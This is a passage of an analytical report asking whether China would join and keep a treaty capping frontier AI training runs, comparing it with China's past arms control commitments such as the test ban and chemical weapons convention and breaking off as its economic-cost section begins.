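# Would China accept and keep binding limits on frontier AI? The costs and benefits compared with past arms control

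## Two readings of China's treaty record and what an AI limit would require

At the end of the 1970s China belonged to almost none of the world's arms control agreements and viewed them with some hostility. Over the next two decades it joined most of the important ones. It entered the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants (Medeiros 2002, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*). It also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions and is not yet in force. Scholars broadly agree on this record but disagree about why China joined. Some think that Chinese officials came to accept the rules, or at least wanted the good opinion of other states. Others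 think that China gave up little by joining and that the treaties served its interests.

Some researchers want the United States and China to limit by treaty how frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is trained. Whether China would accept and keep such a limit depends partly on why it kept earlier ones. But the stakes have changed. AI is central to China's economic plans, and it is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment and knowledge serve civilian and military purposes. Inspectors would have to enter data centres, and nobody yet knows how useful the technology would be in war.

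### The socialization reading

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, makes the fullest case for the first view in *Social States* (2007). He studied Chinese diplomats in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000 and asked why a rising power would accept constraints that did nothing for its relative strength. His answer was socialization, in which a newcomer adopts a group's ways of thinking and acting. He divides this process into mimicking, social influence and persuasion. In this report, "the socialization reading" means the view that China's restraint came partly from norms its officials absorbed and from concern for its standing among other states.

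In mimicking, a cautious newcomer copies the other participants before it knows the rules. Johnston's example is China's entry into the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. Ambrosetti's (2010) review of Johnston's *Social States* describes how the Chinese foreign ministry built up a group of arms control experts on the model of other delegations, with the same working papers and the same technical style of argument. These experts gained the lead in coordinating policy over rivals in the army and the nuclear weapons establishment, because the negotiations kept getting faster and more complicated and required people who could follow them. This could have happened without anyone's convictions changing, but China now had officials whose careers depended on its continued participation in the negotiations.

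With social influence, a state changes its conduct to win approval or avoid blame. Johnston's cases are the CTBT and the 1996 revision of an international protocol on landmines. In both, according to Ambrosetti's summary, the burden fell on the Chinese army, while diplomats looked for compromises that would protect China's image as a responsible great power. Criticism from non-Western states after China's nuclear tests of 1993 to 1996 mattered greatly to these diplomats. Blame did not always work, since China refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines outright, and held out against criticism of its human rights record. Johnston's explanation is that only an audience the state identifies with to some degree can confer status on it. So Western activists and a bloc of developing countries may influence Beijing very differently, even if they ask for the same thing.

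Persuasion goes deeper, because officials come to believe that restraint is right or sensible. In an earlier chapter, *Socialization in International Institutions*, Johnston (2003) writes that an official who has been socialized in this full sense does X because it is the right thing to do, while one who has not does X because it leads to something useful. His test case is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a loose security dialogue among Asian and Pacific states, where he thinks Chinese participants were drawn to the idea that states gain security by reassuring one another.

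Johnston also writes that persuasion works best on novices with few settled opinions, in small groups where members trust the speaker, and where the official has fairly wide discretion because the issue is technical or the leadership is not paying attention. Frontier AI is a poor fit for the last condition because China's leaders pay close attention to it. He adds that persuasion can also work against cooperation, since people can persuade each other that they are rivals.

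In the rest of this report, "standing" means other states' approval or blame, which matters only for conduct they can see. An "internalized norm" is a rule that officials follow because they think it is right, even when nobody is watching. Social influence works through standing, and persuasion produces internalized norms. Mimicking does not directly produce either, but it can create the offices and habits through which both later work.

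In 1996, Johnston framed the problem as one of learning versus adaptation. A government adapts when it changes its tactics but keeps its aims and its view of the world. It learns when that view changes, as it might if Chinese officials concluded that an arms race leaves China less secure even when China is doing well in it. Adaptation can reverse as soon as circumstances do, but learning is slower to undo because officials would have to change their minds again.

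### The instrumental reading

On the instrumental reading, China joins and keeps agreements only while they serve its material interests. This reading applies to China a general theory of why states obey rules, which political scientists call rationalist. *Why Comply?* (Checkel 2001) describes the theory: governments weigh benefits against sanctions and change their behaviour accordingly, but belonging to an institution does not change their preferences. They may care about their reputation, but only because a partner known to keep its word gets better terms elsewhere.

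American officials have often held a blunter version of this view. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) collects several examples. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategist early in the first Trump administration, thought the Chinese were "uninterested in meaningful steps" like those Washington and Moscow had taken to reduce nuclear risk. Frank Klotz, who had worked on nuclear policy under Obama, saw no interest in formal talks on limiting China's own arsenal. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, accused China of free-riding. These judgments concern what China would refuse and do not explain why it signed the treaties it did.

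*An Emerging China's Emerging Grand Strategy* (Goldstein 2003) offers a better explanation. Drawing on some 80 hours of interviews, mostly in Beijing, it compares China's diplomacy after 1996 with Bismarck's. In both cases, a rising power reassured its neighbours and tied them to itself so that they would not combine against it. Such cooperation is sincere in a sense, but it depends on the rising power's weakness. Goldstein expected the strategy to last for decades because he expected China to lag behind the United States for that long. He added that if China's relative power rose dramatically, its leaders might feel less need to reassure others and might try to reshape the international system to suit themselves. Much of that rise has since happened, so the treaty record of the 1990s may be a poor guide to an AI limit negotiated today.

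### Why one signature fits both

A Chinese ambassador might sign a treaty and give a speech about the common interests of humanity because officials believe in the treaty, or because they have worked out that they would give up little and please Washington. The speech would probably be the same in both cases, because sounding convinced earns extra goodwill. Johnston concedes that preferences are hard to observe and that a researcher can seldom tell whether an official's words are strategic.

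He therefore sets a demanding test for persuasion. The setting must be one where persuasion could plausibly happen. After officials joined the institution, their arguments must have moved toward the institution's, and their conduct must have changed to match. No material payment or threat may have played a part in the decision.

China's nonproliferation record raises doubts about that last requirement. Medeiros argues that American incentives and pressure had a large and lasting effect on that record, encouraging China to accept nonproliferation principles and coercing it into strict compliance with some of its commitments. He also says that how far China accepted a particular norm was one of the factors that helped or hindered US diplomacy. But he found that Chinese officials regarded some pledges to Washington as political bargaining tools, tied to the general state of relations. Chinese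 support for arms control weakened when the United States pursued missile defence, which Beijing saw as a threat to its core security.

American pressure changed China's nuclear export policy a great deal and its missile export policy much less. On the socialization reading, this may be because the nuclear norm was stronger and Chinese officials had absorbed more of it, but it could also be, as the instrumental reading suggests, because missile sales were worth more to China, both as business and as leverage. The contrast fits either reading, even though comparing two policies under the same outside pressure should be one of the best tests available.

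Ambrosetti objects on other grounds, doubting that concern for reputation can be separated from material power. Standing helps a group of officials obtain resources at home, and when many states condemn China together, a few powerful ones may have influenced the rest. He also thinks Johnston doesn't fully rule out the realist explanation that China's leaders took up regional security talks to counter American pressure.

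The objection is stronger against explanations based on standing than against those based on internalized norms. Johnston himself describes the pursuit of status as a form of calculation, in which the state acts to bring about a consequence. So both sides can agree that China cares what others think. They differ over whether it wants approval for its own sake or for what approval brings, but this matters in practice only if China reaches a point where approval brings it little. The two readings disagree more sharply about internalized norms, because they differ over whether any Chinese officials would keep a rule when they could gain by secretly breaking it.

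### A concrete limit

The chapters that follow work from one detailed draft treaty, because asking what China would do under "an AI treaty" is too vague to be very useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The draft aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it is safe to do so, possibly for decades.

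The draft's central rule limits the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. It prohibits new runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. Existing models could stay in use, but Chinese companies could not train new ones at that scale.

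Enforcing the rule depends on knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and bring them into monitored facilities. No one could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, outside those facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest companies. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

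The draft also restricts some research, though it acknowledges that this is normally a bad idea. It does so because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the level that anyone would be monitoring. Governments would verify the research ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. The draft's rough guess is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

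The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council governing the agreement. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI programme. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice benefits from AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and end the American lead.

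No government has adopted the draft. Its authors wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose a staged route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Others have suggested looser arrangements, such as government licensing of AI developers or a joint international project. China might well accept one of these while refusing the full version. The strict draft is useful here because it gives specific numbers and covers all the main costs.

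Here, a compute cap means a legal ceiling on the computing power used to train a model or held by a country. A training limit means any binding rule on which AI models may be trained, whether set by computing power, capability or method. The MIRI draft sets a compute cap of 10^24 for training a model but does not cap a country's total stock of chips. The draft as a whole is a training limit because it also restricts methods.

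### Joining and keeping

China's choice has two stages, and the considerations at each are different. At the first stage, China gains by joining if

D + R + P + S + N > E + M + X

where the letters stand for the following.

| Letter | Meaning | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | The rival's restraint | American developers also stop at 10^24 FLOP |
| R | Lower shared danger | Less risk from AI that nobody can control, and from its misuse |
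| P | Side payments: money, technology or market access given for joining or staying | Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| S | Standing | Approval for joining, blame for refusing |
| N | Internalized norms | The weight officials give to the limit because they think it right |
| E | Growth forgone | Products and productivity that larger models would have brought |
| M | Military capability forgone | Weapons, intelligence and planning tools that China does not develop |
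| X | Secrets exposed to inspectors | Whatever people with access to the chips could learn |

This comparison assumes that the alternative is no agreement. The draft needs both Washington and Beijing, so a Chinese refusal would leave the two countries racing. If a coalition went ahead without China, staying out would be less attractive to Beijing, because the draft denies outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them.

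Once inside, China faces a second choice. Suppose it could secretly train a forbidden model. Call the gain from doing so g, the chance of detection p, and the material loss if caught L. That loss would include sanctions and, probably more important, the end of American restraint. Getting caught also costs standing. The expected penalty is therefore p(L + S). An internalized norm adds a cost that officials bear whether or not anyone finds out, so China keeps the limit if

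g < p(L + S) + N

S means slightly different things in the two formulas. In the first, it is the approval that comes with joining, and in the second, it is the approval China would lose if exposed.

The most important feature of the second formula is that p, the chance of detection, multiplies standing but not the internalized norm, N. If China could hide a training run perfectly, p would be zero, and neither sanctions nor the world's disapproval would hold it back. Only N would still deter cheating, because an internalized norm doesn't depend on others finding out.

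Rearranging the formula gives the chance of detection that an agreement needs:

p > (g − N) / (L + S)

If N is zero, the required chance of detection is the gain from cheating divided by the loss from exposure. Every increase in N lowers that chance, and if N exceeds g, the agreement would hold without any inspection. If g is larger than L, S and N combined, even certain detection is not enough, and China would break the limit openly if it could not do so in secret.

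These formulas are a way to compare past treaties with an AI limit, not a claim about how Beijing calculates. Chinese officials are unlikely to measure growth and honour on a single scale, and different officials have different things to lose, which is why Johnston thinks studies of socialization should look at individuals and small groups. The terms also affect one another. Closer inspection raises p, which helps the agreement last, but it also raises X, which makes China less willing to join.

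On the instrumental reading, N is close to zero and S is ordinary reputation, which is valuable only because it makes future bargains easier. If Goldstein is right about the source of China's restraint, S should also shrink as China grows stronger and needs others' trust less. An AI limit would then depend on its material terms and on whether violations can be detected. On the socialization reading, S and N are both real and can grow as Chinese officials spend years working in the institution that runs the agreement.

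N can grow, but it would probably be small at signing on either reading, because there is no settled norm against large training runs that officials could have absorbed. Chemical weapons had horrified people for decades before the CWC, whereas a training run that uses 10^25 FLOP has no such history, and people in most places regard it as an achievement. Apart from the value of standing, the two readings therefore predict much the same about whether China would sign. Their predictions differ later, when the agreement has run for some years and China has a chance to cheat.

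Even those who accept Johnston's account can doubt that N would grow. He described a China that was new to arms control, and novices are the easiest to persuade. Checkel found something similar when he compared how Germany and Ukraine responded to new European norms on citizenship and minorities. Persuasion explained more in Ukraine, a new state with many inexperienced officials, while calculation explained more in Germany, which had established institutions. Citizenship law is very different from arms control, but the comparison suggests that what worked on China in 1980 may work less well now that its diplomats have four decades of arms control experience. However, no country's diplomats, including America's, have experience enforcing a limit on AI training, so all of them would be novices on that subject.

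## What past arms control cost China and what it gained

China's record of keeping arms control treaties is good evidence that it would keep an AI limit only if some of those treaties were hard to keep, and most were not. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) left China's forces as they were, and the Chemical Weapons Convention removed a weapon that a nuclear power could easily do without. Promises not to export missiles and nuclear equipment did cost Chinese companies money, and China kept them less well. The nuclear test ban was different because it limited China's own nuclear weapons while China was still improving them.

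### The cheap treaties

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, twelve years after it opened for signature. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. China says it has never had such weapons. If that is true, it gave up nothing by joining, and if it had a secret programme, it did not have to allow inspections. Membership brought a little respectability and required almost no sacrifice, so joining does not show whether China believed in the ban.

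Under the NPT, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any. China was one of the five, so it did not have to give up any warheads when it joined in 1992. International inspectors visit only the civilian plants that China offers for inspection. China had to drop its old complaint that the treaty discriminated against developing countries. It also took on a legal duty not to help others build the bomb, though it had already said in the 1980s that it would not advocate, encourage or engage in proliferation.

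Washington had made membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) a condition for fully carrying out a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, and China's nuclear industry wanted the American technology. Nancy Gallagher, who describes this in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, thinks the prospect of getting that technology was not enough to persuade Beijing to join. In her account, China waited until the superpowers had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and cut their long-range ones, and until Washington had promised to remove its nuclear artillery and bombs from South Korea. That promise made China safer, though Washington did not make it in exchange for China joining the treaty. Joining also helped China's image, because so many developing countries had already accepted the treaty.

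The NPT alone did not make China careful about nuclear exports. By 1996 a Chinese supplier had sold ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to a Pakistani plant that was not under international inspection. Beijing promised to stop assisting such plants after Washington threatened sanctions, according to *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000).

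China signed the CWC in January 1993, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in 1997. Gill and Medeiros count this as only the second time, after the test ban, that China had joined other states in accepting verifiable limits on its own weapons. China gave up little military capability, since it declared that its chemical weapons programme had been small and was already dismantled. The treaty was a heavier burden on its chemical companies, which must report certain activities and admit inspectors.

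Staying out would have hurt those companies too, because the CWC restricts members' trade in listed chemicals with non-members. China also gained a benefit that few other members did, because the convention obliges Japan to clear up, at its own expense, the chemical shells its army abandoned in China before the end of the Second World War. In material terms alone, China probably gained more than it lost by joining.

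### Export controls and lost sales

Export controls cost China more because parts of the state had come to depend on arms sales to survive. In the 1980s the government cut the army by more than a quarter and bought fewer weapons, so defence companies had to find money elsewhere. Three research academies that were short of funds designed the M-9, M-11 and M-7 missiles specifically to earn foreign currency. In 1988 China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. When the foreign ministry worried about the diplomatic damage from such deals, officials at Polytechnologies, an arms exporter under the army's general staff, replied that raising funds for China's modernization came first.

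Washington rewarded Chinese restraint fairly openly. In 1987 it stopped relaxing its controls on technology sales to China because Iran had received Chinese Silkworm anti-ship missiles, then resumed relaxing them a few months later, after Beijing privately promised to end the shipments. It lifted another set of sanctions in response to China's written and verbal pledges on ballistic missiles in 1991 and 1992. In 1997 China promised no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the Clinton administration brought the 1985 US-China nuclear agreement into effect.

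That last bargain cost China's nuclear exporters the sale of two 300-megawatt power reactors and a plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Several Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that American technology was not the main attraction, because Russia, France and Canada would sell China similar technology. The leadership wanted better relations with the United States. This fits the instrumental reading if "material interests" include a good relationship with the world's largest economy.

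These promises changed what China sold. By 1998, according to the CIA, China had apparently stopped shipping two types of anti-ship missile to Iran, as it had promised the year before, although some Chinese manufacturers had opposed the decision. The change was smaller for ballistic missiles. China accepted the original 1987 guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries that restricts exports of longer-range missiles, but not the annex listing the components to control. The M-7, with a range of 180 kilometres, was too short-range for the guidelines to restrict. Chinese companies kept selling Iran gyroscopes, accelerometers and machine tools, some of which may have helped it build missiles of much longer range.

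### What the test ban took away

In 1992, when Congress halted American nuclear testing and told the next administration to seek a worldwide ban by 1996, China was in the middle of a series of underground tests. It wanted to replace liquid-fuelled missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy could find and destroy, with mobile solid-fuelled missiles. These needed smaller warheads that were just as powerful. China also wanted safety features against accidental detonation, and it was considering missiles with several warheads, which the other four recognised nuclear powers already had.

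China had conducted 45 nuclear tests when it stopped testing, by Gill and Medeiros's count, or 46 by Gallagher's. Gallagher counts 1,030 for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union and Russia, and 210 for France. Britain had conducted only 45 but could use American data. A country with few test results finds it harder to change the core of a warhead and trust that it will still work, so the test ban was a heavier burden for China than for the others. China also had fewer experienced designers and weaker computer simulations to make up for its limited test data.

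Officials in Beijing disagreed over whether to accept a ban on nuclear tests. People in the army and the nuclear weapons laboratories said China was not technically ready for a ban, though they did not reject one outright. They feared that American missile defences would widen the already large gap with the United States. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that the American demand to ban every nuclear explosion was unreasonable. The foreign ministry answered that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry.

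China gave way on several points in the last year of talks. It dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasts for large construction projects, stopped insisting that the nuclear powers promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and compromised on inspections. It then stopped testing in 1996, although it could have reserved the right to continue until the treaty took effect.

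### The case for standing

Johnston treats the test ban as a case of social influence, and events support him. Four of the five nuclear powers had paused testing by the end of 1992. France ran a final series of tests from September 1995 to January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing as the negotiations neared their end. China had already opposed a United Nations resolution in December 1995 that urged a halt.

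Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, formally protested. President Jiang Zemin replied that China understood their environmental concerns but said there was no evidence of harm. When Beijing announced its moratorium in July 1996, it said the decision was partly a response to the appeal from the many states without nuclear weapons. None of these states could have forced China to stop, but they belonged to the developing world that China claimed to speak for, so they were the kind of audience whose approval Johnston expects to matter.

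*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a study published by Stanford University's centre for international security, gives a similar account of the moratorium. According to the study, Beijing wanted to reassure others that it would sign on time and to show that it was adapting to a worldwide trend towards cooperation and nuclear reductions.

Using evidence up to the autumn of 1995, Johnston himself predicted that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not accept a complete test ban in 1996 if the ban constrained its weapons programme. China accepted the ban within a year. His failed prediction is some evidence against the instrumental reading, because he also reasoned from relative power and made the prediction before the outcome was known. But he may have overestimated how much China still needed from its tests.

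Even if standing decided the matter, Chinese leaders may not have internalized a norm against testing. Gill and Medeiros find that the public justifications for signing appealed to Chinese national interests and show little sign of a new belief in shared security. Johnston's theory allows for this because, as Foot points out in a review of *Social States*, he also looks for behaviour that fits a group's norms when nobody's beliefs have changed. The test ban is therefore evidence that S, the value of standing, was large in 1996, but it provides almost no evidence about N.

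### The material explanations

The timing of China's last nuclear tests suggests that it put finishing them ahead of winning international approval. It carried out six tests in the 25 months before its moratorium, about twice its historical rate, and some took place in July or August, outside its usual testing season. Its early negotiating positions, especially on peaceful explosions and inspections, slowed the treaty talks. In June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it backed away from its main objections to the treaty.

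Still, China doesn't seem to have finished all the tests it wanted. Gallagher reports that experts from the army and the weapons laboratory said the ban cut short a planned series of tests and would halt, or at least slow, the development of essentially new warheads. Both accounts can be true if China completed its most important tests and gave up the rest. In that case, it sacrificed less than a comparison of 45 tests with 1,030 suggests.

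China may also have known more about warhead design than outsiders realised. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress alleged that China had stolen design information on American warheads, including the advanced W-88. The Chinese government denied this and said its own scientists had mastered warhead miniaturization in the 1970s and 1980s. Under either version, China would have given up less by accepting the ban. The Chinese version deserves some caution, though, because a government accused of stealing a design has a strong reason to say it didn't need it.

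In return, the treaty stopped testing by four countries with far more money and experience than China, and Beijing hoped that international pressure would make India sign too. Chinese officials also concluded that they could deter an attack without further tests, in a world where nuclear weapons seemed to matter less. Gallagher gives this conclusion the most weight. She argues that China signed because its leaders believed the superpowers were moving towards China's own view that a small retaliatory force is enough, not because China had learned to think about arms control as Americans do.

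China also had Japanese aid at stake. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and some analysts suggested that Beijing cancelled another test that autumn to avoid further cuts. In 1996 Japan considered stopping its much larger low-interest loans but never did. After China signed, the two countries began negotiating a loan package worth about $5.3 billion, and in 1997 Japan restored the grants. The prospect of losing such loans may well have influenced China's decision to sign, but it can hardly explain the whole decision, since China tested several more times after Japan first cut its aid.

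The evidence that the United States offered China an inducement to sign is weaker and second-hand. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, cites a New York Times report that in 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry offered China technology for simulating nuclear tests in exchange for its signature. According to Gallagher, China wanted to work with the United States on maintaining weapons without testing, but opposition in Congress ruled this out. If China signed in the hope of such help, it did not receive it.

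The last material explanation is that the CTBT is not yet in force. It takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, so any one of the 44 can block it. Neither the United States nor China has ratified. China was among the states that insisted on these strict terms, and The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames the deadlock more on China's stubbornness than on India's refusal to sign. So China could win credit for signing a treaty that might never fully bind it. However, China began its testing moratorium without waiting for any state to ratify.

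Later events gave China reasons to reconsider. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, and the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty restricting missile defences. China still announced no new tests and promised to ratify once the United States did. On the socialization reading, it had come to value its reputation or the rule itself. On the instrumental reading, it had a lot to lose by resuming tests first, because other countries would have detected any large explosion and the United States could have resumed testing with better laboratories and a longer record.

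### Accusations of secret testing

Explosions too small to detect reliably are a better test of the two readings, because China is unlikely to face sanctions or blame for them. The United States now accuses China of cheating with such an explosion. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used "decoupling", which usually means setting off a device inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor. US officials put its size at 10 tons of TNT (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026), roughly 1/1,500 the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

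The organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network did not support the charge. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the Kazakh station had recorded two small events 12 seconds apart, both well below the level at which the network can normally identify a nuclear test. According to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, he added that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. Batool's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* also suggests the charge could serve a political purpose, by helping Washington press China into talks or making a return to testing seem normal.

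In September 2026 American officials revealed that the United States and China had been quietly discussing ways to reduce nuclear risk. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the two sides had met on the margins of conferences in Geneva, New York and Morocco. The talks did not aim at an arms control agreement, which China strongly opposes. The newspaper's *中美据报私下探讨核武问题 消息指双方下月继续跟进* adds that experts have suggested placing seismic or radiation sensors at or near test sites. CNN then reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association.

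The United States is also trying to improve its own detection of nuclear tests. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to better detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that a week later the US mission to the United Nations advertised an event with the claim that the norm against testing is "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". That claim is close to a purely instrumental reading, in which a rule restrains nobody if the chance of detection, p, is close to zero.

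The public evidence doesn't settle whether China tested. If it did, its officials broke the rule when they thought they could hide it, and N was too small to stop them. If it did not, it may have passed up many chances to run small tests in secret. That would be some evidence of an internalized norm, but only if tests this small would have helped Chinese weapons designers. If they would not have helped, g was also close to zero and China wasn't tempted to test.

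### Does good compliance mean anything?

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how to interpret a record like this one. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took a hopeful view, arguing that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, governments too weak to control what happens on their territory, and the time it takes to put new rules into practice, rather than to deliberate cheating. They recommended clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping struggling states, with sanctions playing only a small part.

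George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. A deeper treaty can bring larger benefits to everyone, but it also makes cheating more profitable, because a state gains more by breaking a strict limit while its rivals obey. Greater depth raises g in the condition g < p(L + S) + N, so something on the right-hand side must rise too. Downs and his colleagues thought it would usually have to be punishment.

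China's compliance with its treaties broadly looks best where it gave up least, as under the NPT's rules for its own arsenal, and worst where companies lost sales. The Biological Weapons Convention is hard to count for or against this pattern because it has no inspections, so a clean record may only mean that nobody has checked for violations.

However, China did not always keep commitments that were easy to meet. It used to report its arms trade each year to a voluntary United Nations register, which took little effort and required no disarmament. It stopped reporting for 1997 and 1998 because the United States had listed its exports to Taiwan there, and China does not accept that Taiwan is a state. The theory of shallow treaties does not predict that a state would stop meeting such an easy commitment over a political dispute.

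The export cases also give the Chayeses considerable support. Trade liberalization created thousands of small and medium-sized Chinese companies that dealt with foreigners, and the government lacked the resources to tell them all about the new rules. In 1998 Beijing abolished some of the bodies that had supervised sensitive exports, which left it unclear who was responsible. Gill and Medeiros add that Chinese companies might treat the regulations as general guidance, as they had treated government directives under the planned economy. Under these conditions, some illicit sales could have happened even if the leadership wanted to prevent them.

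Vague wording is a less convincing excuse because Beijing helped keep the wording vague. It declined to accept the missile regime's annex and would not show American negotiators its own list of controlled items. After the United States announced that the reactor sale to Iran was over, China described the sale as suspended. These ambiguities left room for trade that China had reason to continue. Technical help would have fixed companies' ignorance of the rules, but it would have done little to change the government's preference for loose rules.

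The test ban does not fully support either argument. It restricted China enough to divide its government, yet China has kept it for thirty years, apart from the disputed event of 2020, even though no international body could punish a violation. Downs and his colleagues could reply that China complied because the United States might otherwise have resumed testing. If they are right, China's restraint under an AI limit would depend heavily on whether the United States could quickly resume training larger models after a breach, and on whether Beijing believed that it would.

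### The limit China refused

China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting the size of nuclear arsenals. In the early 1980s it said it would consider talks once the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988, before they had done so, it was asking for "drastic" reductions instead. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and President Trump has urged China to join a three-way replacement. Beijing answers that its stockpile is far smaller. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 warheads and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

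A limit would freeze China in third place or, if the ceilings were equal, open its growing arsenal to scrutiny. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Jonathan Czin, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, told reporters that the Chinese see arms control talks with the United States as a trap to contain them. Scholars who leave out China's refusal and study only the treaties it signed will tend to overestimate how much it would concede in the next one, because those are the cases where it found the terms acceptable.

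### The costs side by side

| Commitment | Economic cost | Military cost | Inspection | Side payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1984 | Negligible | None, if China had no programme | None | None known |
| NPT, 1992 | Some nuclear exports | None | Only at civilian plants China offers | Access to US civilian nuclear technology |
| CWC, signed 1993 | Reporting and inspections for chemical companies | A minor weapon | Chemical plants, with provision for short-notice visits elsewhere | Continued chemical trade and a Japanese clean-up |
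| Missile and nuclear export controls, 1980s to 2000 | Lost sales of missiles and reactors | None to China's own forces | None, though US intelligence watched shipments | Relief from sanctions and nuclear cooperation |
| CTBT, signed 1996 | Negligible | Slower warhead development | Remote sensors, with on-site visits only once in force | Renewed Japanese aid and a reported US offer of technology |
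| Three-way nuclear limits, refused | Probably small | A ceiling on a growing arsenal | Probably visits to military sites | None known |

China's past arms control commitments offer no close precedent for the economic effects of an AI limit. Export controls hurt a few state-owned arms and nuclear companies, whereas a training limit could affect businesses throughout the economy. Side payments have a closer precedent, because the United States has already traded technology and relief from sanctions for Chinese restraint and could offer AI chips in the same way.

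The closest precedent for inspecting AI is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which brought foreign inspectors into commercial plants. But AI inspectors would need continuing access to the main equipment of an industry that the US and Chinese governments both regard as strategic, which chemical inspectors do not need. The closest precedent for the military sacrifice is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but when China signed it, China already had a working nuclear deterrent and a fairly good idea of what more testing would have added. Under AI limits, it would be giving up weapons and tools whose value nobody can yet estimate. No treaty that China has signed required both a large economic sacrifice and a large military one, and when Washington proposed a ceiling on China's nuclear arsenal, the military sacrifice alone was enough for China to refuse.

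## What a training limit would cost China's economy

A ban on training new frontier models would probably cost China's economy little in its first few years. The government's growth strategy depends mainly on getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, and they could keep using existing models. A cap on the country's total computing power would cost much more, because it would restrict use as well as training. A ban on research would do most of its damage later, by slowing the work that makes models cheaper and better. So E, the growth China forgoes by joining, could be small or very large, depending on which limits the treaty contains.

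### What Beijing wants from AI

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its full AI Plus programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The cabinet told ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and reach 90% by 2030. It also expects the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030.

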